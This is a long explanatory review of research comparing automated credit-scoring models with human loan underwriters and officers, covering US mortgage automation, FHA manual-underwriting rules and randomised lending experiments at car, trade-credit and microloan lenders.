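### Models that fail when lenders respond to them

A score can become less accurate even if every input is true. Suppose 100 borrowers have the same credit score, but 20 have a problem that only a careful interview would reveal. Those 20 default at a rate of 40%, and the other 80 at 5%. If a lender interviews everyone and refuses the 20, its default rate is 5%, and a model fitted to its loans will predict 5% for that score. If the lender then stops interviewing and approves all 100, 12 will default. Some of the model's apparent accuracy came from officers' high-side overrides, which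 are refusals of applicants whose scores passed the cutoff.

*The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) argues that US lenders had less reason to consider anything investors couldn't see as they sold investors more subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. In a 2009 draft, Rajan and colleagues report that credit scores and loan-to-value ratios explained 3% of the variation in interest rates in 1997 and almost 50% in 2006. A default model fitted to loans from 1997–2000 predicted too few defaults on later loans. Its errors were largest for borrowers with low scores, small down payments or little documentation, for whom soft information matters most.

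Falling house prices also increased defaults, but the model underpredicted defaults even for loans made in 2001–2004, when prices were rising. About half the error remained after the researchers accounted for price changes and kept updating the model.

Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, show that lenders' incentives can't fully explain why default models fail. Using mortgages made between 2004 and 2016, they found that both standard models and machine learning often predicted later defaults badly, even after 2008, when sales of loans without agency backing had largely stopped. They attribute this to changes in how borrowers' characteristics relate to later events that trigger default. A lender whose model starts to fail therefore can't assume that its officers are to blame, but it would have reason to check if the errors were concentrated among poorly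 documented borrowers.

### The dispute over the 620 cutoff

Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig found in 2010 that low-documentation mortgages defaulted more often when the borrower's credit score was just above 620 than when it was just below, even though a borrower with a score of 621 should be very slightly safer than one with 619. Lenders could sell loans above 620 more easily, so the researchers concluded that lenders had screened those borrowers less carefully.

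Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman replied that 620 was a screening rule lenders had adopted, following guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages. If lenders screened applicants below 620 more closely, those loans would default less often whether or not selling loans made lenders careless. The jump in defaults at 620 would then reflect the effect of closer screening, but would not explain why lenders screened less above the cutoff.

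Later evidence partly supports the original argument. According to Griffin, a 2012 study by Keys, Seru and Vig found that borrower characteristics a bank did not report to investors, such as self-employment, were distinctly worse just above the threshold. Griffin and Maturana found that hidden second mortgages also jumped there. A lender's own rule requiring closer checks below 620 could explain the first result, because those checks would screen out weaker borrowers. The rule explains the second result less naturally, because a lender doesn't need closer checks to discover a second mortgage it made itself.

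The jump matters more than its cause for judging the value of discretion. Under both explanations, lenders examined borrowers just below 620 more closely, and those they approved defaulted less often than borrowers with slightly higher scores.

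## Automated and manual mortgage underwriting in the United States since the 1990s

The 620 cutoff goes back to a July 1995 letter from Freddie Mac to lenders about using FICO, a widely used US credit score. *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting and the Growth in Credit, 1985–2015* (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, 2019) quotes the letter's advice. Lenders could give a "basic" review to borrowers who scored above 660, but had to look more closely at those between 620 and 660 and examine the whole credit history of anyone below 620. Freddie Mac had found that borrowers below 620 were more than 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those above 660. The score determined how carefully an underwriter read the file, but the underwriter still made the decision. Software began to take over many of those decisions the same year.

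### From knockout rules to default models

Before 1990, lenders assessed mortgage applications with *knockout rules*, which set limits on ratios such as debt payments to income. The usual limits were 28% of income for housing costs and 36% for all debt payments. Lenders also limited the *loan-to-value ratio*, the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. When an application exceeded a limit, the underwriter had to judge whether a *compensating factor*, such as a large down payment or an excellent credit record, made up for it.

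Underwriters had little chance to learn how much one factor should offset another, because mortgage defaults are rare and each underwriter saw only a few. In the early 1990s, several companies tried to program underwriters' reasoning into software. The programs were fast and consistent, but they copied human judgement without testing whether it was right, and by 1995 the industry seriously doubted their accuracy.

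Statistical models fitted to the records of many past loans worked better. Freddie Mac used such a model in Loan Prospector, launched in 1995, and Fannie Mae introduced its own system, Desktop Underwriter, at about the same time. Nine companies used Loan Prospector at first, and more than 14,000 lenders and brokers used it by mid-2002, according to ALTA's *Freddie Mac's Loan Prospector® Celebrates 20 Million Loans* (2002). By then, about two-thirds of US home mortgages went through one of these two systems or a lender's own, as Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006) notes.

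### How the systems combine risks

The formulas in both systems are secret, but Freddie Mac published a one-page worksheet based on the same kind of model. Underwriters used it for Affordable Gold, a programme for borrowers whom lenders had underserved. They added or subtracted "risk units" for each feature of the application, and a total of 15 or less met Freddie Mac's standards. Foote and colleagues work through three invented loans:

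| | Loan A | Loan B | Loan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-to-value ratio | 90% (0) | 90% (0) | 99.5% (+13) |
| FICO score | Over 790 (−16) | 640 (+17) | Over 790 (−16) |
| Debt payments as a share of income | Over 50.5% (+30) | Below 32.6% (0) | 50.5% (+18) |
| Savings, in months of payments | 2–3 (0) | 2–3 (0) | 5 (−6) |
| Interest rate | Fixed (0) | Fixed (0) | Adjustable (+6) |
| Total | 14 (pass) | 17 (fail) | 15 (pass) |

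Knockout rules on debt would have given the opposite results. Loans A and C exceed even Affordable Gold's relaxed debt limit of at most 42%, while Loan B is well within the usual limit. Heavy debts still counted against a borrower on the worksheet, but a high credit score could offset them.

Adding up risks can also count against an applicant. Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, pointed out in American Banker's *Freddie Mac Exec Details Evolution of Credit Scoring* that the old guidelines gave no way to identify when several risk factors together made an otherwise sound application too risky. An applicant just inside every limit would pass the knockout rules but might fail the worksheet.

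The models gave less weight to debt payments because they only weakly predicted default once other facts were known. Borrowers typically default when they lose income and owe more than the home is worth, so selling it would not repay the loan. Someone who loses her job may be unable to pay the mortgage whether it took 25% or 45% of her salary.

### What happens to a referred loan

If Loan Prospector returned "accept", Freddie Mac would buy the loan without analysing it further. If it returned "caution" or "refer", the lender had to investigate before selling the loan to Freddie Mac. Approving a referred loan was not an override, because the system had not rejected it.

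The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages for many borrowers with low credit scores or small down payments, has a similar system called the TOTAL Scorecard. Gao, Yi and Zhang explain in *Algorithmic Underwriting in High Risk Mortgage Markets* that the scorecard uses more than a hundred pieces of data and returns either "accept" or "refer". After a referral, an underwriter has to collect more documents and make the decision, which can take several weeks.

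If an applicant has no credit score, the underwriter might build a credit history from other sources. She can ask how he plans to repay the loan, and may also find that the documents overstate his likely income.

The limits on an underwriter's discretion can also depend on the borrower's credit score. Inside Mortgage Finance's *Comment Sought on Key Change in Manual Underwriting* reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which oversees the FHA, proposed lowering a credit score threshold from 620 to 580 so that more manually underwritten borrowers could use compensating factors.

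### Human reviewers and Loan Prospector on the same loans

*A Shift in the Mortgage Landscape* (2000), an article by John Straka that Foote and colleagues summarise, describes an unplanned test of human judgement at Freddie Mac. The company had bought about 1,000 Affordable Gold loans from a major lender and then found that their risks fell outside its guidelines. Scoring 700 of the loans with the worksheet took a few hours, while human underwriters took six months to review all 1,000. Both methods rated about half of the loans as good enough to buy, but they often disagreed about which ones.

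Over the next three years, the foreclosure rate was almost three times higher for loans that failed the worksheet than for those that passed. Loans that the underwriters had rejected performed about the same as those they had approved. Straka concluded that the underwriters' ratings were "not much better (if better) than flipping coins".

Gates, Perry and Zorn (2002) tested Loan Prospector on the same set of loans, so their study and Straka's are not independent evidence. They applied the 1995 and 2000 versions of the system to the old files and compared the results with the underwriters' ratings. *Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn 2003) repeats the comparison with delinquency records up to mid-2001. The rates below show how often loans fell 90 days behind, with the rate for the whole sample set at 1.

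| Who accepted the loan | 1995 version: share of loans | Relative delinquency | 2000 version: share of loans | Relative delinquency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underwriters and Loan Prospector | 24.0% | 0.21 | 44.7% | 0.66 |
| Only Loan Prospector | 20.8% | 0.21 | 42.7% | 0.75 |
| Only underwriters | 27.5% | 1.75 | 6.9% | 3.52 |
| Neither | 27.7% | 1.52 | 5.8% | 2.55 |

If 10% of all loans fell 90 days behind, the rate would be about 2% for loans that only the 1995 version of Loan Prospector accepted and 17.5% for those that only the underwriters accepted. Once Loan Prospector had accepted a loan, the underwriters' opinion of it added no useful information.

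The 2000 version would have accepted 87% of the loans, almost twice as many as the 1995 version. Gates and colleagues link rising acceptance rates to better predictions, but Freddie Mac must also have become willing to take more risk. If the newer version accepted everything the older one did, the table implies that the additional loans had a delinquency rate about 1.2 times the sample average. Of the 2002 applications from low- and moderate-income households, the 1995 version would have accepted 52%, while the 2002 version accepted 83%.

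Gates and Zorn worked at Freddie Mac, which had a stake in the result. In 1996 the company had assured a US senator in writing that its system would be more accurate than human underwriters. The gap is too large to dismiss for that reason, but the test put the underwriters at a disadvantage. They reviewed files rather than meeting borrowers, so they had little soft information. The original lender had also approved every loan already, so it had probably rejected the applicants whom a person would most easily recognise as bad risks. The results are good evidence against having people review completed files without a score, but weaker evidence about loan officers who know the borrower.

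### Whether automation loosened lending before 2008

Automated underwriting let some people borrow more relative to their incomes. A 1996 article by Freddie Mac staff described Louise Beyler, a self-employed woman who earned $19,000 a year and wanted to buy a $105,500 home. The payments would take nearly 45% of her income, but the lender approved her in three days.

To find out how common such lending became, Foote and colleagues estimated how closely the size of new mortgages followed borrowers' incomes each year:

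log(loan) = α + β × log(income)

A borrower with 10% more income has a loan about 10% larger if β is 1, and about 5% larger if β is 0.5. When lenders relax income limits, people with lower incomes can take out bigger loans, so β falls. Because borrowers and brokers sometimes inflated the incomes on applications, the researchers relied on neighbourhood census figures and a separate household survey.

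Both sources show β falling in the 1990s but not during the housing boom of the 2000s, when loans grew at all income levels. Foote and colleagues conclude that automation loosened income limits in the 1990s, while expectations of rising house prices drove the later boom. The looser limits mainly benefited young people with at least some college education, whose incomes were low but likely to rise. Among households headed by someone aged 25 to 29, home ownership rose sharply for this group after 1994 and barely changed for the less educated.

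The timing alone does not prove that software was responsible, since the government was also encouraging lenders to serve more low-income borrowers. Foote and colleagues reply that β stayed low after those policies changed. *Financial Technology and the 1990s Housing Boom* (2025), a Dallas Fed working paper, tests the software's effect more directly by looking at places where lenders adopted Loan Prospector early. Adoption increased lending at high loan-to-income ratios by about 18%, and these places had an early housing boom.

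Both papers find that automated systems loosened lending, but Foote and colleagues describe the effects on the national mortgage market as modest, whereas the Dallas Fed paper finds that the systems raised house prices substantially. These findings do not mean that software is always more lenient than people. Early versions of Desktop Underwriter mostly automated Fannie Mae's existing manual rules, while Loan Prospector introduced new statistical ones. The new rules changed who could borrow, and software made it possible to apply them to millions of loans.

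### Speed and defaults at online lenders

Automation also saved time. After adjusting for differences between lenders and borrowers, Foote and colleagues found that the time needed to refinance a mortgage fell sharply between 1995 and 1998. They found no similar drop for home purchases, where the closing date often depends on when the buyer and seller can move.

Fuster, Plosser and colleagues (2019) studied a later stage of automation in *The Role of Technology in Mortgage Lending*. Using data from 2010 to 2016, they compared lenders that let customers complete the whole application online with lenders that didn't. The online lenders, whose market share grew from 2% to 8%, processed applications about 20% faster. In their 2018 working paper, they estimated the time saved at about 10 days and found that it was greatest for refinancing. When nationwide applications doubled, processing took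 7.5 days longer at online lenders and 13.5 days longer at others.

FHA loans from online lenders also defaulted about 25% less often than similar loans from other lenders. The researchers suggest that checking bank and tax records electronically may catch more fraud. Borrowers who choose to apply online may also be safer in ways the data don't record. Another study the researchers cite found little difference in defaults on loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

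This comparison provides little evidence about whether underwriters should have discretion, because the online lenders still employed underwriters and the traditional lenders also used automated systems. The faster service did not noticeably help people who had trouble getting credit elsewhere.

### When the FHA stopped requiring manual review

The FHA provided a better test of manual underwriting by changing who had to go through it. From April 2013, it required manual underwriting for every applicant with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income, regardless of the rest of the application. It dropped this requirement in August 2016, so the TOTAL Scorecard could accept such applicants again.

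Gao and colleagues compared loans from the year before the change with loans from the year after, using borrowers the rule had never affected as a comparison group. Before the change, 8–9% of loans to borrowers with low credit scores went to people whose debt payments exceeded 43% of their income. Five months after the change, the share was nearly 37%. Some of these borrowers would previously have taken a smaller loan to stay under the limit, but the number of loans to people with low scores also rose, by an estimated 10.3%.

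About 6% of loans in the study fell at least 90 days behind within two years. That rate did not detectably increase among the affected loans relative to others, even in areas where unemployment rose most. If underwriters had been using soft information to turn away the worst risks, delinquency should have risen once the scorecard could approve these loans without an underwriter.

The results do not show that the underwriters were useless. They still decided some of the hardest cases, because the scorecard could refer applicants it could not clearly accept. Relatively few borrowers had obtained these loans under the old rule, and those who persisted through weeks of manual review may have been unusual.

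Underwriters may also have refused good applicants to protect their employers. If an FHA loan defaults and the agency finds a mistake in the underwriting, it can hold the lender liable. This risk is lower when the FHA's own scorecard approved the borrower. Lending to people with low scores grew by 16% at banks and 11% at other lenders, which fits this explanation because the researchers expected banks to worry more about such penalties.

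The gains were uneven by income and race. Among borrowers with low scores, loans rose by 14% for those with higher incomes and 4% for those with lower incomes. The FHA's overall risk increased slightly because it insured more high-risk loans, even though each type of loan was no riskier than before. Gao and colleagues estimate that an extra 0.0182% a year in insurance premiums, or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan, would cover the cost.

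In March 2019 the FHA partly reversed the change. *Manual Underwriting for Higher-Risk FHA Loans* (Brooks, 2019) reports that the agency again required manual underwriting for applicants with low credit scores and high debts, to limit its credit risk. The new policy mainly affected people with several risk factors, and Gao and colleagues found that it had little effect on the number of loans to the group they studied.

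### Rules in 2025 and 2026

Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's automated systems generally required a credit score of about 620 for approval. ConsumerAffairs reports that the companies removed this minimum for loans submitted after 16 November 2025, so the software can now weigh a low score against the rest of the application. Other requirements remain, including documented income, two years of stable employment and limits on debt relative to income, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts (2026). The FHA still requires a score of at least 580 for its standard loan with a 3.5% down payment.

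The companies are also changing which scores they accept. In April 2026, the FHFA, the federal agency that regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, announced in *Homebuying Advances into New Era of Credit Score Competition* (2026) that both companies and the FHA would adopt two newer scores, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T. Since 9 September, all Fannie Mae lenders have been able to choose between VantageScore 4.0 and the older Classic FICO for loans that go through Desktop Underwriter, according to Fannie Mae's *VantageScore® 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026). That month, 37% of applications in the system included a VantageScore, as Bolivar (2026) reports in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*. FICO 10T will take longer. The FHFA wants both companies to be using it fully by September 2028, as Once (2026) reports in *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for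 full rollout of FICO 10T*.

Lenders who can choose which score to submit have a new way to influence the result without altering any facts. If a borrower scores 670 under one model and 690 under the other, the lender can submit the 690. The National Taxpayers Union's *Federal Watchdog Overrides Fannie and Freddie, Overruns Taxpayer Protections on Credit Scoring* warns that this could leave Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with riskier loans than the scores suggest, especially now that the automated systems have no minimum score. This warning is a prediction, and it comes from a group that campaigns against costs to taxpayers.

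Manual underwriting has not gained the same flexibility. For loans that a person underwrites, Fannie Mae still requires Classic FICO and a minimum score. Desktop Underwriter can approve a borrower below that minimum if the rest of the application is strong enough. But if it refers the borrower for manual underwriting instead, the underwriter cannot approve the loan for sale to Fannie Mae, whatever the compensating factors.

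## Randomised comparisons of machine, human and combined credit decisions

When US mortgage lenders automated underwriting, they rarely sent similar borrowers to software and to people at the same time, so it was hard to tell which did better. Other kinds of lender have since run randomised experiments. A car-loan company compared software with its human underwriters, a credit-scoring firm let some clients depart more freely from its recommendations, and researchers at a Chinese microlender varied how much reviewers knew about a model's reasoning. These experiments test different things, so better results from software in one do not contradict a gain from human judgement in another.

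### A pricing formula against human underwriters

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies a large US lender that buys car loans from dealers. When a customer needs financing, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, which bid for the loan. In 2013 the lender began randomly assigning half of its applications to an automated system, which made the lending decision and set the terms without human involvement, and the other half to its underwriters. About 2 million applications from more than 4,000 dealers led to some 140,000 loans.

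The machine's loans earned 10.2% more profit than the underwriters' loans, with a present value of about $2,910 for every $10,000 invested, compared with $2,640. The machine's loans carried interest rates 0.44 percentage points higher, yet defaulted 6.8% less often (about 21.9% of the time rather than 23.5%).

About 40% of the loans were still running when the data ended in July 2019, so the researchers had to estimate their remaining payments. The result does not depend on these estimates. Among the roughly 19,000 loans whose full term had passed, the machine's advantage was 2.5 percentage points in profit and 1.7 points in defaults, close to the figures for the whole sample.

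The machine was fairly simple. According to the study's online appendix, it put each borrower's details into an equation that the lender had derived from a regression on default risk. The underwriters worked from a guideline that sorted applications into a few risk tiers, each with a single interest rate, so the experiment compared two ways of pricing loans as well as people and software. The underwriters might have done better if they had seen the equation's estimate for each borrower.

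At this lender, the underwriters did worst with complicated or risky borrowers, although people often defend human underwriting by saying it handles such borrowers better. The table shows how much more profit the machine's loans earned, in percentage points of the amount invested, with borrowers divided into thirds by credit score and by debt payments as a share of income.

| | Heavy debts | Medium debts | Light debts |
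|---|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 5.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Medium credit score | 3.5 | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| High credit score | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

In the table, machine decisions were 2.6 points ahead of human ones even among borrowers with high scores and light debts. This doesn't quite support Jansen and colleagues' description of the two as performing similarly on simple, low-risk loans.

They also measured complexity directly, as the size of a default model's expected error on a loan with the same characteristics. The machine's lead grew with complexity even after they accounted for the likelihood of default. They suggest that people struggle to combine many facts at once. Indarte (2021), who discussed the study at a conference, suggested that underwriters may also be able to manipulate complex loans more easily. The underwriters had a reason to do so, because the lender paid them an average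 of $41 per contract plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed.

### Risky loans just below the 125% limit

The lender required an exception and a higher interest rate if a high-risk borrower's loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. (A car loan can exceed the car's value because buyers often add taxes, fees or the unpaid balance on their last car.) An underwriter with an incentive to win the loan would therefore prefer a risky borrower at 124.9% to the same borrower at 125.1%, because she could make a more attractive bid.

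Jansen and colleagues showed in 2021 that the underwriters' loans bunched just below the limit. Borrowers just below the limit had lower credit scores, heavier debts and more past bankruptcies than the underwriters' other borrowers near it. The next table gives the three-year default rate for loans between 122.5% and 127.5% of the car's value, relative to the underwriters' loans that were not just below the limit.

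| | Elsewhere in the range | Just below the limit (124.5–125%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | Baseline | 6.5 points higher |
| Machine | 1.2 points lower | 2.7 points lower |

The machine's advantage was 9.2 points just below the limit and 1.2 points elsewhere, where the difference was small enough to be chance. Its profit advantage rose from 2.3 to 7.5 points.

Loan officers at the European bank described earlier got applications past a cutoff by changing inputs. An underwriter at the car lender could have done the same by overstating a car's value. To check for this, Jansen and colleagues predicted each car's value from its make, model, age and mileage. They found no sign that underwriters inflated values just below the limit. More likely, the underwriters bid hardest for risky borrowers whose loans were already under it. For loans between 124% and 126% of the car's value, underwriters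 charged about 0.17 points less than the machine above the limit and 0.44 points less below it.

This is good evidence of an agency problem, because someone who merely found loans hard to assess would have no reason to do so much worse at 124.9% than at 126%. But the machine also earned more on loans far from the limit, so bidding around this one rule cannot explain its whole advantage.

### What random assignment did not settle

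Random assignment made the two groups of applications comparable, but not the resulting loans, because a loan appears in the data only if the lender approved the application and then won the bidding. Suppose the underwriters and the machine receive the same mix of applicants and are equally good at telling safe borrowers from risky ones. The underwriters win 50 safe borrowers, of whom 10% default, and 50 risky ones, of whom 40% default, so their default rate is 25%. The machine charges risky borrowers more, and wins 50 safe ones but only 30 risky ones. Its default rate is about 21%, although it is no better at recognising risk.

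The lender would still be right to prefer the machine in that case, because it would price loans better. The machine also made about 49% of the loans in one large subsample, so its higher profit per loan did not come from lending to far fewer people. But the experiment cannot show how much of the gap in defaults came from judging borrowers better and how much from losing auctions for loans it was better off without. It also cannot show whether the machine or the human underwriters turned away good applicants. Indarte wanted data on rejected applicants for another reason, to confirm that the lender had assigned applications at random.

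She also doubted that the result would hold where soft information matters more, as in small business lending. A higher interest rate may cause fewer defaults on car loans than on other loans, because people need their cars to get to work and try hard to keep them.

No underwriter in this experiment saw the formula's recommendation, and nobody could override it. The results support replacing these underwriters with this formula, but they don't show what would happen if underwriters could override it.

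### More discretion for suppliers that already use a model

Costello, Down and Mehta (2019), in *Machine + Man*, came closer to testing overrides by making them easier for some lenders than for others. The lenders were suppliers that deliver goods to other businesses and let them pay later, which is called *trade credit*. The supplier usually charges no interest, so its main decision is how much each customer may owe.

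The 428 suppliers in the experiment subscribed to a service called Credit2B and had nearly 500,000 customers in total. Credit2B's neural network predicted whether each customer would pay late, and the service turned the prediction into a score from 0 to 100 and a recommended credit line. (Costello sits on Credit2B's advisory board.) On 30 November 2018, the service gave about half of the suppliers, chosen at random, a slider that started at the recommended credit line and could be moved up or down to reflect their "expertise and private information". The other suppliers saw only the fixed figure, and neither group knew about the experiment.

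The suppliers already had some discretion before the experiment, when the amount a customer owed differed from the recommendation by 62% on average. But many suppliers required their credit staff to attach a Credit2B report to each approval. Moving the slider changed the credit line printed in the report, so an employee could depart from the model and still meet this requirement. Credit2B did not save the slider movements, so the researchers compared actual lending with the model's recommendations. Departures from the recommendations grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider than among the others.

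These suppliers made many small cuts and fewer large increases, which shifted credit towards customers with lower scores without raising total lending. They were more likely to have commented on the customers for whom they departed furthest from the model, which suggests that they had some private information, though it was not always very good. One supplier wrote that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had been "cool enough" to offer 45-day terms from the start.

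Even so, the extra discretion helped. Over the three months to February 2019, payment behaviour and credit scores improved more among customers of suppliers with the slider. This difference appeared only among very opaque businesses, meaning private firms with no public accounts and no presence on Facebook, Twitter or LinkedIn. There was no difference among listed companies or private firms with social media accounts.

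Costello and colleagues conclude that models can now do much of what once required a relationship with the borrower, even for many small private firms. That may be right, but their data allow a simpler explanation. Suppliers with the slider did not detectably increase their departures from the model for private firms with social media accounts. If they hardly overrode the model for these customers, the lack of improvement doesn't show that overrides would have failed. It may mean that the suppliers followed the model when they had nothing to add, which is what a firm would want.

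### Higher risk in exchange for sales

The slider had a different effect where suppliers faced strong competition for a customer. In those cases, customers' credit risk worsened for suppliers with the slider relative to those without it, but future sales orders rose more.

It can make sense for a supplier to accept more risk than a bank because the supplier also earns a profit on the goods. Suppose a supplier buys goods for $7,000 and sells them on credit for $10,000. It makes $3,000 if the customer pays and loses $7,000 if the customer never does, so it breaks even when the chance of payment is 70%. A bank that lends $10,000 for a year at 10% interest makes $1,000 or loses as much as $10,000, so it needs the chance of repayment to be about 91%. Credit2B's model predicted only late payment, so a supplier that extended more credit than the model advised could have been accounting for its profit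 on the goods, which the model was not designed to include.

It could also have been giving in to its sales staff. Costello and colleagues could not observe the incentives of the people who set the credit lines, and higher orders don't prove that profits rose. Three months is long enough to see late payments on short-term trade credit but too short to show whether the new customers were worth having.

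### Showing reviewers the model's reasons

Lu and Zhang (2025), in *1 + 1 > 2?*, ran a two-stage experiment at a large microloan company in Asia in which reviewers kept their discretion. The experiment varied how much information reviewers had about applicants, whether they worked with a machine, and whether the machine explained its recommendations. Arizona State University's business school (2025), where Lu works, reports that the smaller applicant file contained 12 common items, such as income, home ownership and payment history with other microlenders, and that the larger one added about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use, spending on gaming cards, and visits to places such as malls and hospitals.

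| Who made the decision | Default rate |
|---|---|
| The company, before it introduced AI | 12.8% |
| People with the larger file | 10.6% |
| Machine with the larger file | 5.2% |
| People with the larger file, the machine's recommendation and its reasons | 3.1% |

The machine cut the default rate by about half compared with people who had the same file, and adding human reviewers cut it by another 2.1 percentage points. Reviewers improved on the machine only when they had both the larger file and the explanations.

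The business school's article gives no approval rates with these figures, and a lender can reduce defaults by approving fewer people. The 3.1% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the reviewers approved about as many applicants as the machine did.

Lu and Zhang give a plausible account of why reviewers needed both the explanation and the larger file. They found that an explanation could prompt reviewers to connect a fact that had weighed heavily in the machine's score with another that it had not taken into account. For example, suppose the machine marks an applicant down for visiting a hospital almost every day. A reviewer who sees this reason and notices that the applicant is a nurse can correct the mistake. Without the explanation, the reviewer would not know which of some 70 items had lowered the score, and the smaller file might not show where the applicant works.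 Lu and Zhang also report that this rethinking narrowed gender gaps.

### Better-targeted overrides

Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *The Power of Disagreement*, used a similar design, giving reviewers either limited or rich information, with or without the algorithm's rationale. People and the algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, although the size of the gain varied across the four combinations. Decision quality also depended on how often reviewers disagreed. Too much disagreement made decisions worse, as Lu explains in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026).

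He says that showing reviewers the algorithm's reasons helped them choose when to disagree with it, but did not make them disagree much more often. This can improve decisions. Suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applications and wrong about the other 100.

| | Without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Total overrides | 80 | 85 |
| Wrong recommendations corrected | 40 | 60 |
| Right recommendations overturned | 40 | 25 |
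| Correct final decisions | 900 | 935 |

When reviewers see the reasons, they override only five more recommendations, but their overrides prevent a net 35 mistakes instead of none. Because right recommendations outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, overrides improve accuracy only if reviewers are more than nine times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. Without reasons, they override 40% of the wrong recommendations and 4.4% of the right ones, which is exactly nine times. Reviewers who are sceptical of every recommendation do more harm as the algorithm becomes more accurate. If it were right 95% of the time, they would have to be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one to improve accuracy.

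In the experiment, the most useful clue for reviewers was what Wang and colleagues call self-contradiction, where the factors the algorithm highlighted did not fit together. For example, an algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant while listing a high income and a clean payment record among its main reasons. Reviewers were more likely to disagree in such cases, and more likely to be right when they did. General differences between how people and the algorithm made decisions also led to more disagreement but did not improve the results, so a reviewer who overrides the algorithm because she would have weighed the facts differently probably adds little.

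The example counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a lender may lose more from a default than from refusing a good borrower. According to Lu, the combined decisions rejected fewer qualified applicants without significantly increasing bad approvals. That would benefit borrowers as well as the lender, but it is harder to establish than a fall in defaults because there are no repayment outcomes for rejected applicants.

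These findings suggest a different way to choose which applications a person reviews. Lu and Zhang suggest leaving borderline cases to the machine and using people to correct its errors when an applicant's characteristics form no clear pattern, whereas lenders often refer applicants whose scores fall in a middle band. If every fact about a borrower is mediocre, a middling score is probably fair, and a reviewer has little to correct. If the same score reflects a perfect payment record and a sudden rise in debt, it is worth finding out why the debt rose.

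The two microloan studies share two authors and have closely related designs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams at different lenders would be. However, Lu and Zhang found that people improved on the machine only when they had both rich information and explanations, whereas Wang and colleagues report a more general advantage for combined decisions. The safer conclusion is that explanations can help when reviewers have enough other information to check them against.

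### Missing facts and misread facts

The experiments' results on whether people help with difficult borrowers appear to conflict, but the borrowers were difficult for different reasons. At the car lender, complex loans were those whose outcome was hard to predict from the recorded facts. The underwriters had little other information, and a formula combines recorded facts better than people do in their heads. The suppliers' most opaque customers had few public records for a model to use, but a supplier that had dealt with them for years could have information that the model lacked. Similarly, Chen and colleagues found that loan officers at their small-business lender added more to profits when they collected and used soft information. The microlender's model had plenty of facts but sometimes misinterpreted them, and its explanations helped reviewers see where.

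A lender that sends every difficult case to a person is therefore likely to get mixed results. If an application is difficult because many recorded facts interact, it should usually stay with the model. A person is more useful when she knows something that is not in the file, or can see that something in the file has led to a wrong prediction.

Competition had a more consistent effect. The car lender's underwriters and the suppliers both took on riskier customers when a rival might otherwise win them. For the suppliers, extra sales may have made up for the risk. Nothing made up for it at the car lender, which earned less on its underwriters' loans and also paid the underwriters for each contract. Clearer explanations would not have removed their reason to favour risky borrowers just below the 125% limit.

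The car lender could learn more by adding to its experiment a third group in which underwriters see the formula's decision and interest rate and can change either. If these underwriters did at least as well as the formula, the crude tiers in their old guideline were probably much of the problem. If their loans still bunched below 125%, the commission would be the more likely cause, and the lender could test that by paying some underwriters based on profit instead.

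## Credit models tested against past human decisions and in economic shocks

Few lenders will randomly assign applications to reviewers, but most have records of old loans, which researchers can use for a retrospective test. They train a model on some of the loans, have it predict how the others turned out, and compare the choices it would have made with those people made. The strictest version trains the model on older loans and tests it on later ones, because lenders can't train a model on future repayments. In either version, the model can choose only among applicants whom people accepted, since nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

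### Loan sizes at a Chinese lender

*Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions* (Liu, 2020) avoids part of that problem by asking only how much to lend to each accepted borrower. The data cover 33,879 small-business loans that a large Chinese lender made between 2011 and 2015, when it had no scoring system. The lender assigned borrowers to officers at random and charged them all about 25% interest, so officers could respond to risk only by refusing a loan or making it smaller.

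Liu trained a model on most of the loans and tested it on the other 6,776. The model reused the loan amounts that officers had approved each month, assigning the largest to the borrowers it rated safest. If officers had lent three borrowers 30,000, 50,000 and 100,000 yuan, the model had those three amounts to assign. It could not assign anyone more than they had asked for.

| Who or what set the loan sizes | Profit as a share of the amount lent |
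|---|---|
| Officers | 15.6% |
| Officers, without their soft information (estimated) | 14.0% |
| Simple linear model | 13.5% |
| Machine-learning model | 21.5% |

The linear model did worse than the officers. It could only add up the separate effect of each fact, while the machine-learning model could also use combinations, such as a degree that matters more in one industry than in another. The officers were poor at ranking the borrowers they accepted. The tenth they seemed to trust least earned the lender 15%, and the tenth they seemed to trust most earned 17%. The machine-learning model's bottom tenth lost the lender 16%, and its top tenth earned 28%.

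Liu could not observe how these borrowers would have repaid loans of a different size, so Liu estimated it using the fact that some officers lent more than others to similar borrowers. The estimate is reasonable on average, but it may not hold for someone whose loan triples. Some borrowers would also have turned down a smaller loan.

### What the officers missed

Officers could see 70 facts about each borrower, or 205 if each category counts separately. The model's predictions drew on 147 of the 205, while each officer used between 25 and 56. Liu reports these counts but doesn't name the facts officers overlooked. Part of the gap may be statistical, because each officer made only a fraction of the loans, and it takes many decisions to detect the effect of a minor fact.

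Officers also overreacted to alarming figures, such as a large drop in cash flow. Such figures were more common among borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% of whom had at least one accounting figure among the worst 5%, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. But officers cut the loans by more than the risk justified, and more experienced officers, if anything, overreacted more.

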